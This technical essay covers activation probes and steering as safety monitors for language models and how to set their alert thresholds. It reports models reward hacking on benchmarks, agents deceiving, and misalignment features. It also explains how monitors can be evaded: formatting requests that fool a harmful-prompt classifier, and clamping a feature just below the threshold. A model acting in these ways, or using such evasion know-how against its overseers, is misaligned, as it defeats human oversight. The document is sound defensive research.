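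The lens also averages over prompts, so its estimate can be wrong for every one of them. If a change raises a word's score by 3 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the rest, the lens gives an increase of 1. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) states more generally that an average Jacobian need not behave like any of the Jacobians that went into it.

A monitor can use the lens without steering anything. Davaripour's shutdown classifier, for example, took 18 of its 50 inputs from lens scores for six words, including "survival" and "shutdown", at three layers. These scores incorporate causal effects averaged over other texts, but computing them for a new prompt is still an observation.

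## Whether features that detect a behaviour also cause it

A feature can predict a behaviour in ordinary runs, change it under steering, do both or do neither.

### Four possible cases

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) reports three of the four cases in one small model, Google's Gemma 2 2B. When asked for data in JSON format, the model always wrapped its answer in code-block markers. A single direction in its activations could be used both to detect this behaviour and to steer it. The direction separated wrapped answers from plain ones, and adding it to the activations removed the markers from every answer. The added vector was only 0.6% as long as a typical activation, and none of 100 random directions had any effect.

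The researchers also asked the model about things that don't exist, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and it often invented an answer. Its activations separated made-up names from real ones perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000. One sparse autoencoder feature was active on 88% of the made-up names and none of the real ones, but amplifying it up to fifty times did not make the model refuse more often. The difference between the average activations for the two kinds of name also separated them perfectly, but adding it to the model's activations made the model refuse less often.

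A third direction, which promotes the words that open a refusal, steered the model towards refusing but was a weak detector of made-up names. It may still predict refusals very well, so detection and steering should be compared on the same behaviour.

Most features neither detect nor steer any given behaviour. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) sampled 100 sparse autoencoder features from every layer of two Gemma 2 models and associated each feature with a set of words. Features in the middle layers mostly did not respond even to their own words in the input, and did not make the model write them. Such features may still do intermediate work that neither test measures.

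### Why the two tests can disagree

A feature that detects a behaviour may be a by-product of whatever causes it. Suppose the computation up to layer 20 determines whether a model will refuse, and layer 25 then records that the reply is a refusal. A probe at layer 25 would predict refusals almost perfectly, but changing the feature there would be too late to affect whether the model refuses.

A feature may also predict a label because something else affects both. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic trained classifiers to recognise harmful prompts about biological weapons, using prompts written by a language model. One feature that counted strongly towards "harmless" was active on instructions for academic formatting, such as a word limit or italic headers. In the synthetic data, these instructions happened to appear mostly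 in harmless prompts.

The researchers then added each of three formatting requests to the end of 300 harmful prompts, making 900 altered prompts. The classifiers had rated the original prompts as harmful with high confidence, but they rated almost all of the altered ones as harmless. The attack also fooled a classifier trained on raw activations, where nobody could have seen the feature by inspecting the weights. The experiment changed the prompts and observed the classifiers, so it shows that the formatting feature was a bad guide to harm, but not whether the feature affects what the language model writes.

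A third possibility is that more than one feature can cause the same behaviour. If either of two features is enough to trigger a refusal and both are active on harmful requests, the model will still refuse when one is removed, even though adding that feature to a harmless request would cause a refusal. Finding that removal has no effect is therefore weak evidence that a feature has no causal role.

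Steering can also cause the opposite error by pushing a feature to values that never occur naturally. The model may then change its behaviour even though the feature's ordinary variation has no effect.

#### Why the best detector may waste part of a push

Even when a concept affects the behaviour, the direction that best detects the concept may not be the best one for changing the behaviour. Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is c + n, where c is 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, and n varies with the topic. The second is n alone. The best probe subtracts the second entry from the first, which cancels n and leaves c, so its direction is (1, −1). The average activations of the two classes differ only in the first entry, so the difference in means is (1, 0).

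A push of length 1 raises the first entry by 0.71 along the probe's direction and by 1 along the difference in means. The probe's direction also lowers the topic entry by 0.71, which may have unrelated effects. The difference in means is therefore the better direction to push if later layers use only the first entry to produce the behaviour. If they instead subtract the topic entry from the first, as the probe does, the probe's direction is better. Fitting a probe uses only activations and labels, so it can't show which of these is true.

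Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, derive a formula that does take the later layers into account. For a small push, the change in the probability of words that express a concept is approximately

capacity × responsiveness × alignment

Capacity measures how much the push changes the model's output overall. Alignment is the correlation between those changes and the concept's words. Responsiveness depends only on P, the probability of those words before the push, and equals √(P(1 − P)). It is 0.5 when P is 50%, about 0.1 when P is 1%, and about 0.01 when P is 0.01%. The same push therefore has much less effect in a context where the concept's words were already unlikely.

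The researchers tested 50 concepts on four models. Steering had 84% less effect when capacity was low and 95% less when responsiveness was low, while low alignment could make steering suppress the concept it was meant to promote. The models' outputs were sensitive to only about 23 to 47 directions, around 1% of those available, and these directions changed with the context. Differences in means had 26% more capacity than linear probes. When the researchers restricted probes to the sensitive directions, median steering performance improved by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, while detection fell by only 3%. Part of the mismatch between detection and steering therefore comes from how people train probes.

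### Early evidence

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT, a model that predicts words from the text on both sides, uses the information that a probe can read. To remove a grammatical property, they trained a probe for it, deleted the directions that probe used, trained another on what remained, and repeated this until no linear probe could do better than guessing. They then measured how well BERT still predicted words, compared with its 94% accuracy before any removal.

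| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed parts of speech | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad parts of speech | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

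Probes could read phrase boundaries with accuracy well above the 59% expected from guessing, yet removing this information did no harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal, although six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. Such information can also be redundant. The researchers had to delete the directions of 18 successive probes before probes could no longer read the start of a phrase.

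The result for phrase boundaries depends on the task. In the experiment above, BERT's input included the word it was predicting. When the researchers hid that word, as in BERT's training, removing information about phrase ends lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, while removing random directions lowered it by 0.4. A property that looks unused in one test may have a small role in another.

Removing information from a model shows whether the model needs it, but not which of several good probes has found the direction the model uses. Marks and Tegmark (*The Geometry of Truth*, 2023) compared probes that classified true and false statements about equally well. They added each probe's direction to the activations of a Llama 2 model while it judged whether a false statement was true. An effect of 0 meant no change, and 1 meant the model called false statements true as confidently as it did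 true ones.

In the 13-billion-parameter model, with probes trained on statements about cities, the logistic regression direction had an effect of 0.13 and the difference-in-means direction had an effect of 0.77. In the 70-billion-parameter model the effects were nearly equal, at 0.55 and 0.58. Part of the gap in the smaller model may come from the size of the push. The researchers scaled each direction so that adding it moved its own probe's score from the average for false statements to the average for true ones. This gives logistic regression a shorter push unless the two directions coincide.

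In the same study, one direction steered the model without reliably detecting truth. The researchers built it from text unrelated to truth, with likely and unlikely endings. On some sets of statements it was worse than chance at recognising truth, but its steering effect in the smaller model was 0.70. On the statements used for steering, however, likelihood and truth had a correlation of 0.95.

### Scoring methods on both tests

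*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) scored methods separately on detection and steering, using 500 concepts at each of two layers in two Gemma 2 models. For steering, a language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
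|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The first three methods were statistically indistinguishable as detectors, but their steering scores differed more than fivefold. The last two rows are more direct evidence because both use features from the same autoencoders. Choosing the feature that best detected each concept raised the AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse.

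Arad and colleagues offer an explanation for why autoencoder features steer models poorly. They gave each feature two scores. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating words that match the words its direction promotes. The output score measures how much amplifying the feature raises the model's probability of writing the promoted words. Few features scored highly on both. Early layers mostly had high input scores, and late layers mostly had high output scores.

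A feature for the word "primary", in layer 8, had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. At high strength it made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". The feature therefore had a causal effect, but it did not make the model write "primary" itself. A feature for "hair", in layer 22, had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and at the right strength it produced fluent sentences about hair. It may still be active just before the model writes "hair" unprompted, which would make it a good detector of that behaviour, but the input score would not show this.

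When Arad and colleagues kept only features with high output scores, steering with autoencoders was two to three times as effective as AxBench had reported. Filtering explains only part of this improvement, because their scores were higher than AxBench's even without it. The best filter raised their own score from 0.29 to 0.55 at one layer and from 0.39 to 0.47 at the other. The filtered averages also seem to leave out concepts whose features failed the filter, which would make the remaining set easier.

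Later work supports the point that the choice of features matters. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, chose and labelled features with a supervised procedure and came close to the AxBench score of LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that the features most correlated with a behaviour were not the best set for steering it. Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, broke a truth probe down into autoencoder features and removed different groups of them. Removing a group chosen partly by how active its features were changed the model's behaviour 17.6% of the time, about three times as often as removing the features most aligned with the probe.

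### Features for misalignment, cheating and deception

OpenAI's "toxic persona" feature is among the best examples of a safety feature that both predicts and steers behaviour. The previous section covers steering. Wang and colleagues measured how much the feature's activity, averaged over 44 prompts, increased after fine-tuning. This increase perfectly separated misaligned models from aligned ones across all the kinds of training data they examined. They also found that the most relevant features could separate the models using just one prompt.

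The feature also gave early warning of misalignment in models trained on mixtures of good and bad data. Its activity rose substantially when only 5% of the data was bad, while misalignment appeared in the models' answers at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks, although that model scored 0% on the main misalignment test.

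The researchers selected the feature partly because it increased in misaligned models, so perfect separation is less surprising than it sounds. The early rise is better evidence because they did not select for it. Both results are about whole models, so they don't show how often the feature would be high in a harmless conversation.

A second feature in the same study, "sarcasm in fiction", could also be used to both predict and control a behaviour. Steering with it made 59% of answers satirical or absurd. The feature was more active in models trained on obviously bad advice than in those trained on subtly bad advice, and the first group gave more satirical answers.

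#### Reward hacking

Goodfire built its reward-hacking direction by subtracting average activations on simple synthetic code examples. The company reports that three open models cheated in 50% to 96% of their runs on three common benchmarks, and that its probes caught cases that a language model reading the written reasoning missed. To check what the direction represents, the researchers looked at the internet text that activated it most. One passage explained how manufacturers might design computers to do well on speed tests instead of in real use, and another described a system that hid information in an image to cheat.

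Both this check and the detection results are observational. They support using the direction as a detector but do not show whether it causes cheating. A direction that is active on text about gaming a metric could represent the topic, the act or both. The company's proposed responses, such as pausing a run or fixing a faulty test environment, would not depend on the direction causing cheating.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) reports that difference-in-means directions detected reward hacking, and that steering with them reduced it. Directions taken from coding tasks also worked on tasks in ordinary language. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) reports that steering against a linear probe's direction reduced detected hacking to zero when the steering was applied only after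 a score triggered it. Steering all the time could also suppress hacking, but the model then sometimes produced no code answer. A fall in hacking is therefore convincing only if the model still does the task.

*Breaking Bad* (2026) addresses the possibility that a probe trained on cheating detects a by-product of it. The researchers built a direction for a state in which a task is "going badly", using no examples of cheating, so the direction can't simply reflect cheating already under way. They then steered with it, and they report that this state comes before reward hacking and helps cause it.

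#### Deception

The evidence on deception is more mixed. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) found signals in an agent's activations that predicted deception before the agent acted. Without steering, half of the runs were honest. Steering raised that share, with the best result at a strength of 2.0. At 2.5, dishonesty fell further but more runs ended in invalid output. The paper concludes that steering changes the behaviour but does not isolate the mechanism behind it. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports cases where detection and control did not go together.

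A deception probe may also respond to something that only resembles deception. *Position* (2026) proposes testing probes on cases where the text contains falsehoods but the model is not trying to mislead anyone, such as sarcasm, characters who hold false beliefs, and a model translating someone else's lie. *Position* also argues that a feature can still be useful for detection when steering with it fails, but that the failure weakens the claim that the feature is part of the mechanism.

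### How often detection and steering agree

The direction that best detects a concept may not be the one that best steers it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* tested a range of directions between a probe that corrects for background variation and the plain difference in means. For a fair comparison, the researchers scaled each steering intervention to change the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount. They tested two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment, in three models at ten depths. The best probe was not the best steering direction in 59 of the 60 combinations.

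The best probes could still steer the models. They had 21% to 64% of the effect of the difference in means for truthfulness, and 99% to 111% for sentiment. The researchers also steered models towards saying they didn't know an answer. On questions where the models had been wrong and unsure, the probe increased such replies by 32, 28 and 18 percentage points in the three models, compared with 44, 30 and 18 for the difference in means.

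No single type of direction always steers better. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) compared directions from logistic regression with directions from differences in means on Llama 3.1 8B. For deception and high-stakes situations, logistic regression was better for detection and differences in means were better for steering. The pattern was reversed for sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's false claim. They attribute this partly to the data.

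Directions with higher probe scores may be more likely to cause the behaviour they detect. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) reports the effect of removing directions that predict whether a model will give in and change its answer. Removing directions with probe scores of 0.632 and 0.710 had no effect, although the 0.632 score was statistically significant. Removing one with a score of 0.778 reduced the number of changed answers by 4.8 percentage points. These are only three results, each from a different model, and the perfect detectors of made-up names show that a high score does not guarantee a causal role.

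How a concept is encoded may matter more for steering than how accurately a probe reads it. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) measured how well 24 kinds of concept could be read in a form that lines up with the model's output words, and found that higher-scoring concepts were easier to steer. Prediction and steering also agreed closely in Anthropic's experiment with emotion vectors, described in the previous section.

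Different interventions on the same feature can also lead to different conclusions about whether it causes a behaviour. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) studied medical errors that a probe could detect. Steering did not correct the errors, and its effect on individual cases did not correlate with the probe's confidence (r = −0.002). But erasing the direction lowered the model's accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. The direction seems to overlap mostly with computations that the model needs for the task, so it has a causal role but isn't useful for correcting errors through steering.

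These studies do not show how often the features used in safety monitors both detect and cause a behaviour, because researchers chose the behaviours, often expecting steering to work or wanting to study why it fails. AxBench has the broadest sample, and its average linear probe detected concepts well but steered poorly. Its concepts came from lists of autoencoder features, though, and were mostly about words and topics, not misconduct. For persona features and reward hacking, several directions both detected and steered the behaviour. The evidence so far suggests that a good detector often has some causal effect, but that its accuracy is a poor guide to the size of the effect.

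## Whether steering curves should decide the threshold

A threshold taken from a steering curve can be very different from one taken from observed scores. If an alert only has to find harmful cases, the operator should use observed scores to set the threshold. Steering experiments are more useful for choosing which features to monitor, testing how easily an attacker could avoid an alert, and designing the response to an alert.

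### Two curves for one feature

For a feature with value a, the two curves are

observational curve: O(a) = P(behaviour | feature = a)

steering curve: C(a) = P(behaviour | feature set to a)

They average over different runs. Let u stand for everything about a run that comes before the feature, such as the topic and the user's wording. If steering changes nothing except the feature, then

O(a) = Σ P(behaviour | a, u) × P(u | a)

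C(a) = Σ P(behaviour | a, u) × P(u)

where both sums cover all possible u. The observational curve includes only runs in which the feature happened to equal a, so prompts that tend to produce that value get more weight. In the steering curve every prompt keeps its usual weight, because the experimenter forces the value a on all of them. The curves would be identical if the feature varied independently of the prompt.

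In the invented service from earlier, 100 of a million daily conversations are harmful. Suppose these are the conversations in which the model gives a harmful answer, and the monitor's score is the value of a single feature. Suppose also that the feature is a by-product, so the prompt determines the answer and changing the feature's value would not change it.

| Feature value | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
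|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful share when the feature has this value | 0.0001% | 0.002% | 0.04% | 0.9% | 15% | 78% | 99% |
| Harmful share when someone sets this value | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |

The steering curve is flat at the base rate, yet a conversation with a natural value of 5 is probably harmful.

*Causality in Bayesian Belief Networks* (2013) notes that without knowing which way the causal relation runs, we can't tell whether moving a barometer by hand would affect the weather. It wouldn't, but someone deciding whether to take an umbrella needs only the forecast. *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2020) uses carrying an umbrella as an example of a decision that changes the loss but has no effect on whether it rains. Economists call public decisions that need only a forecast "prediction policy problems", and *The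 Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2023) explains that these do not directly require causal inference.

### Why the cost rule leaves out the steering curve

The threshold for an alert that only has to find cases depends on O(a), not C(a). The monitor should raise an alert when the odds that a conversation is harmful exceed how bad a false alert is relative to a miss. Nobody has set the feature in that conversation, so the probability of harm at score a is O(a). If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alerts, the monitor should raise an alert once O(a) passes about 0.1%, which happens at a score of 2.27.

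The only causal quantity in the rule is the harm from a miss, which depends on the effect of the response to an alert, not on the effect of the feature. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) argues that accurate predictions often fail to improve outcomes in courts, hospitals and schools. One example is a Wisconsin system that predicts which pupils will drop out. An observational study suggested that it had little or no effect on the pupils' success.

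### What happens if steering sets the threshold

Suppose the operator sets the threshold at the value where steering has half its full effect. The table shows the result if that value is 1 or 6. Losses are measured in false alerts, and a miss counts as 1,000.

| Source of the threshold | Threshold | False alerts a day | Harmful cases caught, of 100 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost rule | 2.27 | 11,700 | 77 | 34,900 |
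| 1% false-positive limit | 2.33 | 10,000 | 75 | 35,000 |
| Steering, half effect at 1 | 1 | 159,000 | 98 | 161,000 |
| Steering, half effect at 6 | 6 | Almost none | 0.1 | 99,900 |
| No monitor | None | 0 | 0 | 100,000 |

With the threshold at 6, the monitor catches about 0.1% of harmful conversations, or roughly one of the 700 each week. With the threshold at 1, it catches nearly all of them, but the false alerts make it worse than having no monitor. A steering curve can rise this low if the experimenter uses questions that give the model a chance to misbehave. Most real conversations that score 1 don't give it that chance.

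The half-effect point could also fall near 2.27, but only by coincidence, because changing the base rate or the cost ratio moves the best threshold without changing a steering curve measured on fixed prompts.

A by-product feature has no half-effect point, so the operator can't use steering to set a threshold for it. But a threshold of 2.33 on the same feature catches 75% of harmful conversations at a 1% false-positive rate.

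Flat steering curves occur in real models too. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) reports them for some of its tests, in which researchers steered at a single point along the direction a probe reads. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that reads whether an answer will be correct. Its author tried seven ways of choosing a steering direction, and none consistently changed the success rate on new questions. One raised the reward during training but did no better than a random direction on 12 new tasks, though evaluations this small could miss a modest effect.

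### When harmful examples are scarce

An operator needs harmful cases to estimate the observational curve, and may have very few. A steering experiment can produce as many as the operator has the resources to run, so the steering curve may seem a more practical guide for setting the threshold.

Setting a threshold from a false-positive limit requires only scores from harmless examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim tested probes trained on very few positive examples, with a future in mind where developers have verified perhaps one to three cases of misalignment. They found that larger models generally needed fewer examples. They caution that success with spam doesn't guarantee success with new and complex kinds of misalignment.

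Steering curves are also too imprecise at the low rates of harm that matter here. In the example, the operator needs to know where the rate of harm reaches 0.1%. Taimeskhanov and colleagues sampled 384 answers at each steering strength, which at a rate of 0.1% would include 0.4 harmful answers on average. It would take about 4,000 answers at each strength just to reduce the standard error to half the rate.

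Steering is more promising as a source of training data. Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, replaced the bad examples in four training sets with text from a steered model, OLMo-2-7B. They trained a different model, Mistral-7B, to detect such text and tested it on real, unsteered responses. For hallucination, sycophancy and answers unfaithful to a given document, the best steering settings produced better detectors than prompting the model for bad examples did. For toxicity, no setting beat prompting.

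These good settings were hard to find. Only 29 of the 112 detectors in the main experiment beat the ones trained on prompted text. Settings that were more successful at producing the target behaviour tended to yield detectors with lower AUROC, perhaps because stronger steering made the text less coherent and less varied. The researchers recommend choosing a setting by the harmonic mean of success, coherence and diversity, although this mean correlated only moderately with AUROC in the main experiment. With one steering method, the best detector of unfaithful answers had an AUROC of about 0.70, which is too low for most alerts. The researchers also replaced real examples with steered text instead of adding to them, so the study doesn't show how much steered text would help an operator who already has some real cases.

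### The circularity trap

Steered runs cannot replace scarce real cases in measuring a probe's detection rate if the operator steers along the probe's own direction. Adding αw to the activation, where w is the probe's weight vector, raises the score by α(w·w) in every run, whatever the model writes. Suppose harmless scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and steering adds 5. With a threshold of 2.33, the probe flags 1% of unsteered runs and 99.6% of steered ones, and its AUROC is above 0.999. A probe with random weights would do equally well if its scores had the same spread and steering along its own direction also added 5.

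Any threshold based on these runs is arbitrary. The midpoint between the steered and unsteered scores is 2.5, but doubling the steering strength moves it to 5.

Steering along a different direction v may not avoid the problem, because the score still changes by α(w·v). The operator can remove the part of v that lies along w, which leaves the score unchanged at the steered layer, but later layers may bring the change back. Steering at an earlier layer than the one the probe reads has a similar weakness, because each layer adds to the output of the layers before it, so some of the added vector usually remains at the probe's layer.

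A better method is to save the text from the steered run, turn off steering, and have the model process the whole text again without reusing the stored activations from the first run, which contain effects of the added vector. The new score then depends only on the text. A judge that doesn't see the score should decide which texts are harmful.

The operator should also reread steered texts in which the model behaved normally. If these texts score as high as the harmful ones, the probe is responding to some other effect of steering, such as repetition or length. Deshpande and colleagues found that stronger steering mostly shortened responses from their 7-billion-parameter model and lengthened those from the 32-billion-parameter version.

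Rereading works better for probes that detect harmful content than for probes that detect intentions, because a model reading a lie may not be in the same state as a model telling one. The choice of text also affects the result. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* shortened reviews from 120 words to the 24 used for steering, and the probes' AUROC fell by 0.014 to 0.025.

The operator can also get harmful runs by eliciting the behaviour through prompts or fine-tuning, which leaves no added vector in the activations. Another option is to train on steered text and test on real cases, as Deshpande and colleagues did. Either way, the final estimate of the detection rate should come from unsteered runs that resemble real misuse.

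### When traffic changes or attackers adapt

A feature that causes a behaviour might remain a good predictor on new traffic. Researchers have tested the general idea on tables of data about people, though not on activations. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), Nastl and Hardt studied 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. They compared models that used every available feature with models that used only features with a causal influence on the outcome. The models with all features were more accurate in every task, both on the original population and on new ones, and the causal models' accuracy fell by at least as much on the new ones.

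*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) objects that the relation between several of the causal features and the outcome had changed between populations. The tasks therefore didn't meet the assumptions under which causal features should do better. The criticism is fair, but an operator has no guarantee that real traffic will meet those assumptions either.

*Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023) compares two models for predicting lung cancer in a simulated example. One used smoking, diet and lung volume, and the other used only the causal features, smoking and diet. The model with all three features was slightly better on a new observational study, but the causal model was better on a randomised trial, where intervention breaks some of the usual links between variables.

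Attackers can break such links as well. In Anthropic's experiment with classifiers for biological weapons, adding a formatting request to a harmful prompt made it look harmless. An attacker can lower a monitored feature that is only a by-product and still get the harmful answer, but lowering a feature the model needs to produce that answer should also prevent the answer.

To test whether the model needs a feature to give harmful answers, the experimenter has to lower the feature on harmful prompts. Raising it on harmless prompts, as many steering experiments do, shows only that the feature can cause such answers. If ablating the feature removes 80% of the harmful answers, an attacker who suppresses it completely should get only about a fifth as many on similar prompts.

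An attacker can avoid an alert by keeping the feature below the threshold, without suppressing it completely. The operator can measure this risk by clamping the feature just below the threshold on harmful prompts. Suppose the threshold is 2.33 and 60 of 100 harmful prompts still succeed with the feature held at 2.3. An attacker who can keep it there will usually succeed without an alert.

This is the best reason to look at a steering curve near the threshold, but it doesn't justify moving the threshold to the point where harmful answers stop. If they stop only at 1, moving the threshold there would again produce 159,000 false alerts a day. Adding a second monitor would be better.

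### Features that only track a topic

Steering can help expose a feature that responds to a topic, such as weapons, rather than to misuse. If raising the feature never makes the model misbehave, the operator has some reason to suspect that it tracks only the topic. However, a topic feature can pass this test, because raising a "weapons" feature may well make the model write about weapons. A good detector can also fail the test, as the by-product in the example would.

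Scoring harmless conversations on the same topic is a more direct check. If the feature activates as strongly for historians and chemistry teachers as for attackers, their false-positive rate will be high whatever the steering curve looks like. Steering results are still useful for deciding which features need this check most and for choosing between two features that detect equally well.

### When the response is itself steering

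Steering evidence matters more if the system responds to an alert by steering the model. Let R(a, c) be the rate of harmful answers among conversations with a natural score of a after the system sets the feature to c. If a harmful answer does harm H and each use of steering costs K, including any damage to good answers, steering is worthwhile when

(O(a) − R(a, c)) × H > K

The operator estimates O(a) from observed scores and estimates R(a, c) by steering conversations with score a. The usual steering curve cannot replace R(a, c) because it averages over all prompts, while the response affects only prompts that raise an alert.

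If steering prevents all harmful answers and costs as much as a false alert, the best threshold in the example remains about 2.27. If it prevents half of them at every score, the best threshold rises by 0.23. If it prevents none, steering is not worth using at any threshold. *RESCUE* (2026), a study of monitors for robot-control models, chose thresholds by minimising the cost of intervention. Five of the eight combinations of monitor and response then raised no alarms on held-out data.

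#### Activation capping

Activation capping is probably the closest published precedent for choosing a threshold by its causal effects. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three open models play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts. They subtracted the average activation during role-play from the average during ordinary answers. The resulting direction measures how close a model is to its usual character as an assistant, with low values meaning that it has drifted away. Capping raises any value below a minimum, τ, to that minimum:

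h ← h − v × min(v·h − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation and v is the direction, scaled to length 1. If τ is 10 and the current value is 7, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds 3v and raises the value to 10. It leaves a value of 12 unchanged.

In unsteered conversations, the researchers found a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 between the value during a role-play prompt and the rate of harmful answers to the next question. Without steering, the models gave harmful answers to 65% to 89% of jailbreak prompts, and steering towards the assistant end lowered these rates significantly.

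Lu and colleagues chose the cap by testing four candidates rather than taking it directly from either result. The candidates were the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the values in 912,000 recorded responses. For each, they measured harmful answers to 1,100 jailbreak prompts and performance on four tests covering instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The 25th percentile gave the best trade-off. Applied to 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B, or 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, it reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance. They seem to have chosen the setting on the same prompts that produced this figure, so the reduction may be smaller on new ones.

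The cap would make a very poor alert threshold. Lu and colleagues note that it is close to the average value for ordinary assistant responses. If those values are roughly symmetrical around their average, about half of ordinary responses fall below the cap, and the invented service would raise about 500,000 alerts a day. Capping these responses does little harm because a value just below the cap needs only a small correction.

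#### Conditional activation steering

Conditional activation steering uses one direction to decide when to act and another to steer. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, compute how closely the activations for a prompt match a "condition vector", which represents harmful requests. If the similarity passes a threshold θ, the system adds a refusal vector v throughout the answer:

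h ← h + f × αv, where f is 1 if the similarity passes θ and 0 otherwise

The researchers chose the steering strength α by hand but set the trigger through an automatic search that used observed scores on labelled prompts, not a steering curve. The search used 4,050 harmful prompts written by a language model and the same number of harmless ones. It tried different layers and similarity thresholds, triggering either above or below the threshold, and kept the combination with the highest F1 score, the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the share of alerts that are correct.

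The trigger made steering much more selective. These are the refusal rates of the model Hermes 2 Pro on new prompts:

| | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 19.3% | 1.0% |
| Steering on every prompt | 98.0% | 91.8% |
| Steering only after the trigger | 83.3% | 2.4% |

A threshold chosen using equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts is too low for a service where misuse is rare. In the invented service, the threshold with the highest F1 score on balanced data is 1.46. It would catch 94 of the 100 harmful conversations but also flag about 73,000 harmless ones a day.

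Davaripour chose the trigger for steering from four candidate classifier thresholds, picking 0.45 based on how the whole procedure affected labelled training scenarios. This differs from reading a threshold off a steering curve, which no published monitor appears to do to set its alert level. Gao, who proposes a standard for judging activation alerts, treats whether intervening helps as a separate question that good alerts cannot settle.

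### A procedure that uses both kinds of evidence

Suppose the operator of the invented service has two candidate features, A and B, and will accept false alerts on at most 1% of harmless conversations. Harmful conversations average 3 on A and 2.5 on B, and harmless ones average 0 on both. The standard deviation is 1 for both groups on both features.

1. The operator decides what an alert will do and what it will count. Here, each alert sends one conversation to a second model.
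2. They measure detection on real, unsteered conversations, including harmless ones about dangerous topics. At a 1% false-positive rate, A catches 75% of harmful conversations and B catches 57%.
3. They ablate each feature on harmful prompts, using random directions as a control and checking that the answers stay coherent. Ablating A changes nothing, while ablating B prevents 80% of the harmful answers.
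4. They decide to monitor both features, because A is the better detector on current traffic and B should be harder to evade.
5. They set both thresholds from harmless scores, allowing each feature a 0.5% false-positive rate. The combined rate is then at most 1%, however the false alerts overlap. Both thresholds are 2.58. A catches 66% of harmful conversations and B catches 47%, so together they catch 82% if their misses are independent, and at least 66% if not.
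6. They test for evasion by clamping B just below 2.58 on harmful prompts and counting the harmful answers that remain. If there are many, they look for another feature to add.
7. After a change in traffic, they reset the thresholds from recent harmless scores. After a model update, they also repeat the ablation and clamping tests, because the features may no longer have the same effects.

Including B helps when attackers adapt. If a new attack lowers A to its level in harmless conversations but doesn't change B, the pair still catches about 47% of harmful conversations. A monitor using only A at a 1% false-positive rate would catch 1%.

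The operator would need at least 598 harmless conversations in the calibration set to guarantee each 0.5% limit with 95% confidence. If they later decide to respond by steering instead of calling a second model, they should first steer a sample of conversations that raised alerts and count how many harmful answers this prevents. That count changes the cost of a miss in the cost rule, and the operator can then check whether the 1% limit still makes sense.

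## Whether acting on an alert improves the outcome

A monitor is worth running only if things go better when the system responds to its alerts than when it never responds. If every outcome is measured on one scale, with harm as a negative amount, the value of responding to scores above t is

V(t) = E[outcome if the system responds to scores above t] − E[outcome if it never responds]

where E is the average over all traffic. A unit that scores t or less has the same outcome either way, so only alerts affect the difference. If Δ(s) is the average improvement from responding to a unit with score s, then

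V(t) = (share of units above t) × (average of Δ(s) over those units)

When Δ(s) rises with the score, the best threshold is the score at which Δ(s) crosses zero. The cost rule is the special case where Δ(s) = P × C_M − (1 − P) × C_F.

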